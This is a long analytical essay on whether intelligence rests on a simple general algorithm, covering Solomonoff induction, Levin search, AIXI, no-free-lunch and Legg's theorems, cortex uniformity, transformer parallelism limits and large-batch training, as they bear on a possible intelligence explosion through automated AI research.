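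It also learns quickly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a guaranteed limit on prediction errors, measured in bits. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. If you combine many predictors and give one of them a weight of w, your total loss will exceed that predictor's loss by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence. With a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, the difference is at most 40 bits, the same as the loss from guessing 40 coin flips. So a learner can allow for an enormous range of patterns and still need only slightly more data than a specialist who already knew the right one.

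No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no procedure can identify all of them. If you ran every program for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that turned out to fit, the total would rise towards the right answer. But *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that you would not know how close you were.

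Better approximations can't fully solve this. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. He constructs the sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability, which a program can do by running the predictor at each step. Sterkenburg relaxes the requirement that the predictor be computable, finds that the same kind of contradiction returns, and concludes that no universal prediction method can exist.

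This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a general algorithm doesn't have to work on every possible problem. The predictor fails on a sequence designed to defeat it, and few research problems are designed that way.

A more practical difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language could have a very short command for printing one particular long string, which would then count as simple. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between them. This difference matters little for very long sequences but can completely change the predictions for a short one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that without a principled way to choose the language, the method is either subjective or essentially uncomputable, and that if it is uncomputable, it is useless as a guide to designing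 AI.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. The guarantee holds because every computable pattern gets some weight, and many other ways of assigning weights would do the same. Solomonoff's theory is therefore weaker support than it might seem for the idea that intelligence comes down to finding short descriptions.

### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a general method that a computer can run to solve problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. A program of ℓ bits gets a 2^−ℓ share of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. If such a program finds the solution in t steps, the search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps.

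The multiplier 2^ℓ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best possible method, apart from a constant factor. But for a program of only 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary text, that factor is about 1.1 trillion. A calculation that takes the right program one second would take the search about 35,000 years. For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

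Parallel hardware helps Levin search very little. The work divides almost perfectly, since different processors can try different programs, but doubling the processors only lets the search reach programs one bit longer in the same time. Levin search meets the scaling claim in that more chips always help, but no realistic number of chips would make it useful for finding an AI design. A 40-bit program adds at most 40 bits to the error of Solomonoff's learner, but finding it with Levin search takes about a trillion times as much computation as running it.

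The same problem affects the best-known theory of general agents. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) combines Solomonoff's predictions with decision theory to define AIXI, an agent that learns about an unknown environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs of up to ℓ bits that take at most t steps, but it needs roughly t × 2^ℓ steps for each decision. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly from Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, say in *From AGI to ASI* that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

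People solve hard problems much faster than this by assuming something about them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives sorting as an example. A method that sorts anything by comparing items needs roughly n log n steps for n items, but one that handles only numbers or short strings needs a number roughly proportional to n. The essay also discusses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method is fast in every case, but programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

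As with the factoring of the 129-digit number, the theoretical worst case didn't prevent progress. But much of the speed came from techniques that people developed for one kind of problem, which is less encouraging for a single algorithm. A fast general algorithm would need assumptions that suit many kinds of problem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet used to argue against the idea of general intelligence, seems to rule out any such assumptions. The version in Lattimore and Hutter (2011), *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, covers an algorithm that is given the correct labels for some items and must predict the rest. If there are k possible labels and every way of assigning them is equally likely, every algorithm gets an average of (k − 1)/k of its predictions wrong. With two labels, it is wrong half the time on average, however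 much data it is given.

For example, suppose four boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and you open the first three and find a 0 in each. Of the 16 ways to fill the boxes, two start with three 0s, and one of these ends in 0 and the other in 1. If all 16 were equally likely to begin with, you have learned nothing about the fourth box.

We rarely have reason to think that all possibilities are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if they were, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. The theorem allows for an algorithm that does well on every problem people care about, provided those problems have something in common.

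Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world problems share simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can print it is at most about one in 500,000. The no free lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over data with no pattern to learn, while real data usually compress well.

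Goldblum and colleagues then examined whether assumptions that suit one field carry over to others. They arranged tables of data, on subjects such as clicks on links and airline delays, as if they were images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned patterns that held up on new data, even though neighbouring numbers in a table aren't related the way neighbouring points in a photograph are. GPT-3 tended to continue number sequences in simple ways, and even untrained language models with random weights were somewhat biased towards simple sequences.

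This is good evidence that the assumptions built into a network can be useful well outside the field it was designed for. It doesn't show that the same network would match the best specialised method in each field. Learning something useful from flight data also falls far short of learning how to do research.

The theoretical guarantees from simplicity are much weaker. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm beats random guessing under a version of Solomonoff's weighting, which makes simple problems more likely. But the proven advantage may be tiny, and they call the result "extremely weak". The choice of examples can matter more than the algorithm. Suppose the task is to label the 16 four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is always the first bit. If an algorithm is trained on only the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits is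 to label everything 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. With examples chosen at random, the same algorithm would probably find the right rule. So even a learner with ideal assumptions can fail if its training covers too little of the world. Reed worries that this would happen to an AI trained entirely inside a data centre.

### Legg's limit on simple predictors

A general algorithm might exist and still be too complicated for a small team to discover. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, found a mathematical limit on how simple a powerful predictor can be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that try to guess the next bit of a sequence. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity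 of a predictor, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Giving it unlimited data and computing power makes no difference.

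The proof is a more precise form of Putnam's argument:

1. Take any predictor p, and write a program that asks p for its next guess and prints the opposite bit.
2. Repeat this forever. The resulting sequence proves p wrong at every step.
3. The program consists of p plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Therefore p must be nearly that complex or more.

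Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, because for every n, a predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn all sequences of complexity up to n. But he allowed the predictor unlimited time, and it runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, so it would be as impractical as Levin search.

Simple predictors can still learn some sequences that are much more complex than themselves. If a block of a million random bits repeats forever, the shortest program that prints the sequence is about a million bits long, but a very short predictor can learn it by looking for repetition. Legg's theorem guarantees that each simple predictor fails on at least one fairly simple sequence, but that sequence may be one that nobody would ever need to predict.

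A program of 1,000 lines with 40 characters each contains about 320,000 bits. It can't learn every pattern much more complex than that, but it might still learn every pattern that matters in AI research. So the theorem rules out a simple algorithm that learns everything up to a high level of complexity, but not one good enough to start an intelligence explosion.

The limit also applies to everything a predictor contains, including what it learned earlier. A short training program can process trillions of words and produce a network that stores a great deal of information from them. The network can then be much more complex than the program, so Legg's theorem allows it to learn more than the program could have learned from scratch. This fits both Hanson's view that a powerful mind needs a lot of content and Turing's hope that a small original mechanism could acquire that content by learning.

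Legg also found that powerful predictors exist beyond a moderate level of complexity, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that any particular one is powerful. Researchers therefore probably couldn't discover the algorithm by mathematics alone and would have to test candidates to find out what they can do.

### Is the cortex one algorithm?

The human brain is the strongest evidence that a general learner can run on a feasible amount of computation. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noted that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about six layers of neurons in similar arrangements nearly everywhere. He proposed that all areas perform the same basic operation, and that an area handles vision or touch because of what it connects to. The "one learning algorithm" view that Cannell supports comes from this hypothesis, and Byrnes's case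 for a simple core depends on something like it.

A team led by Mriganka Sur published the most famous test in 2000. The researchers surgically rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. In the visual cortex, groups of neurons that respond to stimuli with a particular orientation form an orderly map. A similar but less orderly map developed in the ferrets' auditory cortex. The researchers also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights from different directions, and the ferrets seemed able to see with their auditory cortex, at least crudely.

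The physicist Michael Nielsen discusses the experiment in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He finds the result astonishing but considers it limited evidence, because the tests measured only very basic vision. The evidence is also limited because seeing and hearing are both forms of perception. The experiment suggests that two sensory areas can learn in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether areas used for planning or language learn the same way.

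*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds evidence from blind people. Some learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and a 2011 brain-imaging study found that they process the echoes mainly in areas that sighted people use for vision. Others have learned a primitive form of sight using a device that turns images into patterns of sensation on the tongue. Evolution is unlikely to have supplied a separate mechanism for either skill. These cases support the idea that the cortex can learn new jobs, though both involve working out where things are, which the brain already does with other senses.

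### What the genome can hold

A second argument for a simple algorithm is based on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits of information, so the genome holds about 775 megabytes, which have to describe the whole body. Nielsen estimates that the brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, and that even a coarse description of them would take about 70 quadrillion bits. This is more than ten million times what the genome can hold, so the genome can't specify each connection. It can specify only a general layout and rules for growth and learning, and experience has to supply much of the rest.

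Nielsen also estimates how much information separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. The two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. That is about as much information as 25 million words of English text. He thinks a group of specialists could understand it all, even if no individual ever does. He acknowledges that the most important principles might instead be in the DNA that humans and chimpanzees share.

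This argument puts an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's design, but that limit, 16 megabytes, is about 400 times the size of a 1,000-line program. Twenty learning rules that each took 100 kilobytes to specify would fit into two megabytes. The genome argument is good evidence that people acquire most of their detailed knowledge by learning, but it doesn't show whether they do so with one algorithm or 20.

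### The evidence for many circuits

The opposing view is that the brain contains many specialised mechanisms. Anthropologists and psychologists have found complex behaviours that seem common to all human cultures, including music, dance and many features of grammar. Neuroscientists have also linked many abilities to particular brain areas, which are in roughly the same places in everyone. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky concluded that intelligence comes from a large collection of different processes, with no single principle behind them.

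Nielsen doesn't find this convincing, because one set of principles could produce many different structures, as gravity produces the different motions of comets and planets. The consistent location of abilities is also compatible with a uniform cortex. Signals from the eyes always arrive at the same place, so even an area with no special design for vision would become the visual area in nearly everyone. Universal behaviours could also come from people having similar bodies and facing similar problems.

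The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone makes a more detailed case for diversity. In 2014 he, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Thomas Dean published an essay questioning whether the cortex is uniform. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone explains that areas that look alike may differ in ways researchers can't yet see. In 2016 they had no detailed wiring maps of different cortical areas to compare. Evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copy. Hands and feet grow from related genetic programs but aren't interchangeable, and he expects the same of different parts of the cortex.

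Marblestone also separates three claims that people often confuse:

- **A common computation.** Every area of the cortex processes information in the same way.
- **A common learning rule.** Every area changes with experience in the same way, but the areas may end up doing very different computations.
- **A common interface.** The areas exchange information in the same format, but may learn and compute differently.

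He considers the common interface the most plausible and the common computation the least. The ferret experiment mainly supports a common learning rule, since the auditory cortex changed what it did when it received different signals. A common interface could help explain why it was able to receive them.

Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, it would still be only one part of the brain. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, the thalamus passes signals between areas, and the basal ganglia help select actions and learn from reward.

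At the time of the conversation, Marblestone was working on a compromise view, in which the brain has at least one very powerful general learning algorithm but applies it to many different goals. Evolution might have given one area the goal of predicting what the eyes will see next and another the goal of recognising faces. A single learning rule would then produce many specialised circuits. Marblestone thought the brain might well have a small number of basic algorithms, but that "small" could mean 20.

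This lends some support to the commenter who told Byrnes that a fairly simple core might still take twenty separate discoveries. But needing that many discoveries would do little to prevent recursive self-improvement, because researchers could find the components one at a time, perhaps with help from AI systems that already have some of them.

### What transformers have in common

Trained networks have the advantage that researchers know exactly how they built them. For decades, each field of AI had its own methods. Computer vision used hand-designed image features, while researchers used statistical models to find topics in documents. Neural networks replaced many of these methods, but vision and language still used different kinds of network. Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers now perform well at tasks in both fields.

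A transformer first splits its input into small pieces called tokens, such as parts of words, a few characters of computer code or small squares of an image. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through many similar layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens, and the network learns in training which ones are relevant. A second step then processes each token's numbers separately. Most of the network can therefore treat text and images in much the same way, and its calculations suit parallel chips.

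Developers usually train transformers with a form of gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, and the training program calculates how a tiny change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats with new data.

Gradient descent avoids the worst problem with Levin search, which tries every program separately and so gains nothing from one that almost works. Gradient descent can start with a network that works badly and use the network's errors to improve billions of weights at once. It doesn't guarantee the best possible result, but it has worked on many kinds of data. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that adding computation to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

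A working learning procedure can be short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a simplified version of the code behind language models, defines a transformer in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find a program of up to 1,000 lines that implements artificial intelligence, and nanoGPT doesn't prove him wrong. GPT-2 was far below human level, nanoGPT relies on large software libraries, and the code for the best current models is more complicated.

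Developers have also kept improving the procedure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three or more each year, and attribute this largely to many small changes. The transformer is therefore better described as a family of designs that thousands of people are still modifying than as a single finished algorithm.

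### How general are trained networks?

Recent AI systems have succeeded at very different kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues list results including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. One system translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks, and another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Some of the mathematical results they mention are still candidates that others need to check.

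These achievements came from several models with different supporting software, so the list doesn't show that one trained system could do everything on it. It is better evidence that one broad approach can work in many fields.

It is harder to establish how much training is specific to each field. Developers first train a model on a huge variety of material, then train it further on selected tasks, often in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. The same learning procedure can handle every field, but someone has to supply suitable problems and a way of scoring the results. Leading companies publish little about how they divide this extra training among fields, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's mathematical ability comes from general learning and how much from practice at mathematics.

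An algorithm is general if the same network design and training procedure work for both law and programming, even if each field requires new data. People also have to study law before they can practise it. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that comparisons between current AI and AIXI should consider the design and training procedure, not the trained model. But an algorithm that needs millions of examples and a custom scoring system for each job would spread to new fields much more slowly than the one Byrnes imagines, which could learn a new job largely by itself.

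Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think transformers could go much further. A model that learns to predict an enormous range of data has to find many of the patterns in it, and they suggest that such training can approximate Solomonoff induction with limited computing power. Adding planning and decision-making would then bring the system closer to AIXI. If so, deep learning may already be the general algorithm, a possibility AI Impacts also raised.

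The comparison with Solomonoff induction is reasonable, but it guarantees nothing about any real model. As a network grows, its predictions can get closer to Solomonoff's while remaining very far from them, and Putnam's argument means that they could never match on every sequence. Useful data or affordable chips might also run out long before the network's predictions were good enough for the hardest research. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, describe their own arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that fundamental shortcomings of the current approach may soon become apparent.

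The weaknesses they identify in today's models include trouble with robust planning, very long inputs, and continual learning, which means learning from new experience without losing old abilities. Trouble with continual learning could be a serious obstacle to automated AI research. A person who spends three months on a project gets better at it, but most language models keep the same weights while people use them, so they rely on notes and whatever else fits into their input. Better notes and larger inputs may be enough for much of the work. If they aren't, researchers will need to change the learning algorithm, and nobody knows whether that would take another small improvement or the kind of discovery Byrnes expects.

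## How far computation can be spread over parallel hardware

Whether the scaling claim holds for a general algorithm depends on how much of its work can be done in parallel. Computer scientists have long asked the broader question of which problems can be solved much faster with enough processors.

### Problems that divide and problems that don't

Sorting a list divides very well among parallel processors. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a method that gives one processor to every pair of items, so a list of 1,000 items needs a million processors. In a single step, every processor compares its two items and records a 1 if the first is larger and a 0 if it isn't. The number of 1s for an item gives its place in the sorted list. Processors can add up a thousand of these records in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs,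 and so on. The million processors need about a dozen steps to sort the list, compared with roughly 10,000 for one processor.

This puts sorting in the class NC, short for "Nick's class" after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger. A problem of size n is in NC if it can be solved in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows as a fixed power of n. If you double the length of the list, the addition takes only one more round. An NC algorithm can still waste much of its processing capacity, though. In this example, a million processors make the job only about 800 times faster.

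A more obvious method has each processor sort a share of the list and then merges the shares. Extra processors soon stop helping, because the last merge runs on one processor that has to go through every item. The pairwise method removes this serial bottleneck, which comes from the merging method rather than from the sorting problem.

Attempts to parallelize other problems in this way have all failed. In the circuit value problem, you are given a diagram of logic gates, each of which turns its inputs into a 0 or a 1, and must work out the circuit's final output. One processor can easily do this by going through the gates in order. But each gate may depend on an earlier gate, which depends on another, and nobody knows a way to skip ahead that works for every circuit.

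The circuit value problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if many processors could quickly translate every other problem in P into it. A very fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore provide one for every problem in P. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote that they knew of no problem that was provably inherently sequential.

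Parallel hardware can still help with a P-complete problem. If a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 layers of 1,000, 1,000 processors can evaluate it one layer at a time and finish in 1,000 steps, though probably not in a few dozen. Special cases can also be much easier to parallelize. Linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints, is P-complete in general, but it has a highly parallel algorithm if each constraint involves at most two variables.

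### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer is even more parallel than NC requires. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that store numbers with limited precision, as real ones do. They proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do everything such a transformer does in one pass. The circuit can get wider as the input gets longer, and it uses threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. The class of problems that these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

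Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long series of moves, and you have to say where each cup ends up. Many processors could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, getting through a million moves in 20 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, and theorists believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, such as 100, must fail on some sufficiently long list of moves, however it is trained. This would be a limit on transformers rather than on parallel hardware in general, because the cup problem is in NC, the class of problems that parallel processors can solve efficiently.

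Under similar unproven assumptions, a transformer can't exactly solve every system of linear equations in a single pass either. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Parallelism makes it practical to train huge models, so they see this tradeoff as a potential weakness of relying on scale.

These results concern exact answers to sufficiently large problems. They don't rule out a transformer that handles every case of practical size, or one whose answers are usually close enough. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that the limits might help learning by narrowing the range of rules a network can learn, although they had no evidence for this.

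### Restoring the sequential steps

A language model can use several passes to reach an answer by writing out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. In the cup example, the model could write down the order of the cups after every move. Each pass would then need to make only a small change to the latest order.

How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared three lengths for an input of n tokens:

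- **About log n steps** add very little.
- **About n steps** let a transformer follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the shuffling of the cups.
- **A fixed power of n steps** lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, including the circuit value problem.

Their more general result compares a chain of t steps with a Turing machine, a simple model of an ordinary sequential computer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

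TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here TIME(t) is the set of problems that the machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that transformers can solve with t steps of written reasoning. With t steps of reasoning, a transformer can therefore solve any problem that the machine solves in t steps, but none that would take the machine much longer than t² + n² steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its reasoning can simulate any Turing machine.

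The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and some proofs use a slightly modified transformer. Written reasoning is also slow, because a model that follows a million moves this way needs at least a million passes in sequence, while the pairwise method takes 20 rounds.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Some researchers think that the need for sequential computation will limit progress in AI much more widely. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems require models to take more steps in sequence, in addition to doing more computation in parallel. They compare an easy sudoku, where you can fill in many squares independently, with a hard one, where each square depends on the others. The two may take the same total work, but extra helpers speed up only the easy one.

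Their examples include predicting the motion of many colliding objects, making long sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. Even simple rules can create this kind of dependence. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and eight rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Each update produces a new row, and nobody knows a general way to predict a distant row without computing most of the rows in between.

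In one experiment on controlling simulated robots, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better on a humanoid robot than one with four layers of 4,096 units, so doubling the depth helped more than multiplying the width by 16.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and cleans it up over many passes, but more passes don't always add useful sequential computation. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass is in TC⁰ and the model has learned its task well, even infinitely many passes can't take it beyond TC⁰. The proof doesn't cover problems whose solutions become more complex as the input grows. Diffusion models can write many words at once, but the proof is a reason to doubt that they could simply replace step-by-step reasoning.

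Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies to the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may solve most real cases or approximate them well enough. This matters especially for mathematics, where someone could write a word problem that requires a million dependent calculations, but a typical school problem requires only a handful.

The human brain also suggests that research doesn't need an enormous number of sequential steps. If neurons fire about a hundred times a second, as Yudkowsky assumed, fewer than three million firings can follow one another while a mathematician thinks for eight hours. A language model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens a second runs 5,000 layers a second, or three million in ten minutes. The comparison is rough because a layer and a neuron do different work, but it suggests that sequential limits are unlikely to prevent AI from reaching human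 level. They could still limit how much faster than humans it works.

### Why transformers suit parallel training

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous summary and hₜ is the new one. The network can't calculate the hundredth summary until it has the ninety-ninth, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Training then goes through the same steps in reverse to calculate how each weight affected the errors.

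During training, a transformer can predict every word of a text at the same time, because the whole text already exists and the network doesn't need to pass a summary from one word to the next. It predicts each word from the words before it, and a mask hides the later words so that it can't copy the answer. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the text. The transformer loses this advantage when it writes, because it can't process a word that it hasn't generated yet.

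*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes recurrent training as close to the worst case for current hardware, since the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for the next small task. It still recommends more research on recurrent networks, because jobs such as repeatedly improving a piece of code may need sequential computation. If that is right, researchers have responded to the hardware by choosing designs that train quickly but can do less in one pass.

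### Progress that depends on scale

Transformers also need fewer operations than recurrent networks to reach the same performance, and their advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues measured this in their study of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time: the function each unit applies to its input, the way the network represents word order, the methods that keep its numbers in a stable range, and two parts of the procedure for adjusting the weights.

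Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so combining all of them with the switch from a recurrent network to a transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. Text is partly unpredictable, so prediction error has a floor that no model can get below. The error above that floor fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is the number of operations used in training. Halving that part of the error would take roughly 1,700 times as much computation with a transformer and 31,000 times with an LSTM.

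Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Two changes account for most of it:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between network size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times |

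On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, the two scale-dependent changes in the top rows make up 88% of the gain. The total is very uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. In one test, changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs. The two changes still accounted for most of the progress in these tests.

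These figures count only operations, so they leave out the time that transformers save by doing more of those operations at once. They therefore understate the new design's advantage on parallel hardware.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the design used for comparison. Suppose developers train a series of ever larger transformers, each with a feature that makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two compared with ordinary transformers. Researchers who calculate growth from the older design could therefore mistake the benefits of larger training runs for a steady supply of new ideas.

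### Can small experiments find these algorithms?

In a software-driven explosion, AI systems would have to improve algorithms using a limited stock of chips. Forethought uses an earlier version of the Gundlach estimates, which has different totals, to compare efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025 with and without larger training runs. As training runs grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the transformer.

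*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers might quickly invent much better algorithms, but most of the benefit would come only after more chips were available.

The researchers might also fail to recognise the best ideas, because a method that would work very well in a huge training run may look ordinary in a small one, or even worse than the method it should replace. Small runs can also make a method look better than it would be in a large run. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering the training data helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough computing power.

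How serious this is depends on the algorithm. By the estimates Forethought uses, the transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, which is a tiny training run. A small experiment could easily have shown that it was better, though not how much better it would become. The improved balance between network size and data was much harder to spot, because the old and new recommendations performed about equally well at 10²⁰ operations and differed by a factor of ten or more only in the largest runs.

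Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing several small sizes and comparing the trends. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and still found a clear difference between transformers and LSTMs. But trends from small models can mislead. The older recommendation on network size and data came from a 2020 study of this kind, and later researchers traced its error partly to the study's small models.

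Forethought adds that larger experiments make good algorithms easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a poor implementation might look 100 times better than an LSTM, so its discoverer would need less skill. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward it. Forethought considers this likely but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

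A company that stopped buying chips could still find some algorithms that work well only at large scale by occasionally using all its chips for one test. But each large test would leave fewer chips for other work, and the company couldn't directly test algorithms that work well only at scales beyond its stock.

### Limits on one training run

Even with a good algorithm, adding chips to a training run eventually stops making it much faster. Developers commonly split the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the network. At each step, every group uses its share of a batch of data to calculate changes to the weights, and the groups then average their changes. More chips can process a bigger batch in the same time, which makes the average more accurate, so training needs fewer steps. Once the average is accurate enough, however, making the batch even bigger barely reduces the number of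 steps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues described this in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). If B is the batch size, the number of steps is approximately

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

S_min is the number of steps that training would need even with enormous batches, and B_crit is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice that many steps. Increasing the batch size from B_crit to ten times B_crit reduces the number of steps from 2 × S_min to 1.1 × S_min. Using ten times as many chips therefore makes the run only about 1.8 times faster, while the run processes 5.5 times as much data. The number of steps falls with batch size in the same way that running time falls with added processors in Amdahl's law, with S_min as the part that can't shrink.

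McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size varied between tasks, from tens of thousands of images for a standard image-recognition task to millions of observations for programs that play the video game Dota 2. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that it was one to two million tokens near the end of training for the largest models they could train. The critical size rises as a model's predictions improve, so better models can use more chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, with batches of up to 16 million tokens. Training on more than 15 trillion tokens still took about a million sequential steps.

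Developers can also divide the network itself among chips, but the chips then have to exchange results within every step. Doubling the number of chips that share a layer halves each chip's arithmetic but not the time spent exchanging results. As more chips are added, they eventually spend most of their time waiting for data.

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run could be before moving data became a serious problem. Above about 10²⁸ operations, delays in moving data would start to waste a large share of the chips' capacity, and above about 10³¹ the run would be infeasible even with a great deal of waste. The lower figure is 500 times Byrnes's estimate for GPT-4. Forethought mentions a proposal called AI 2040, under which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 and so pass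 both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that larger batches, or networks with fewer but wider layers, might allow much bigger runs.

The three-month assumption matters as much as the limits for a fast intelligence explosion. A company that wants to train a new generation every week has to fit all the steps into a week, so it would reach these limits with a smaller training run. Even if more chips help it train a larger model in three months, they may not help it train the same model in an afternoon.

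### Many attempts or one longer chain

Once a model is trained, a company can use extra chips to let it attempt the same problem many times. A hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens each can run side by side and finish in about the time of one. A single chain of the same total length, 100,000 tokens, takes about a hundred times as long.

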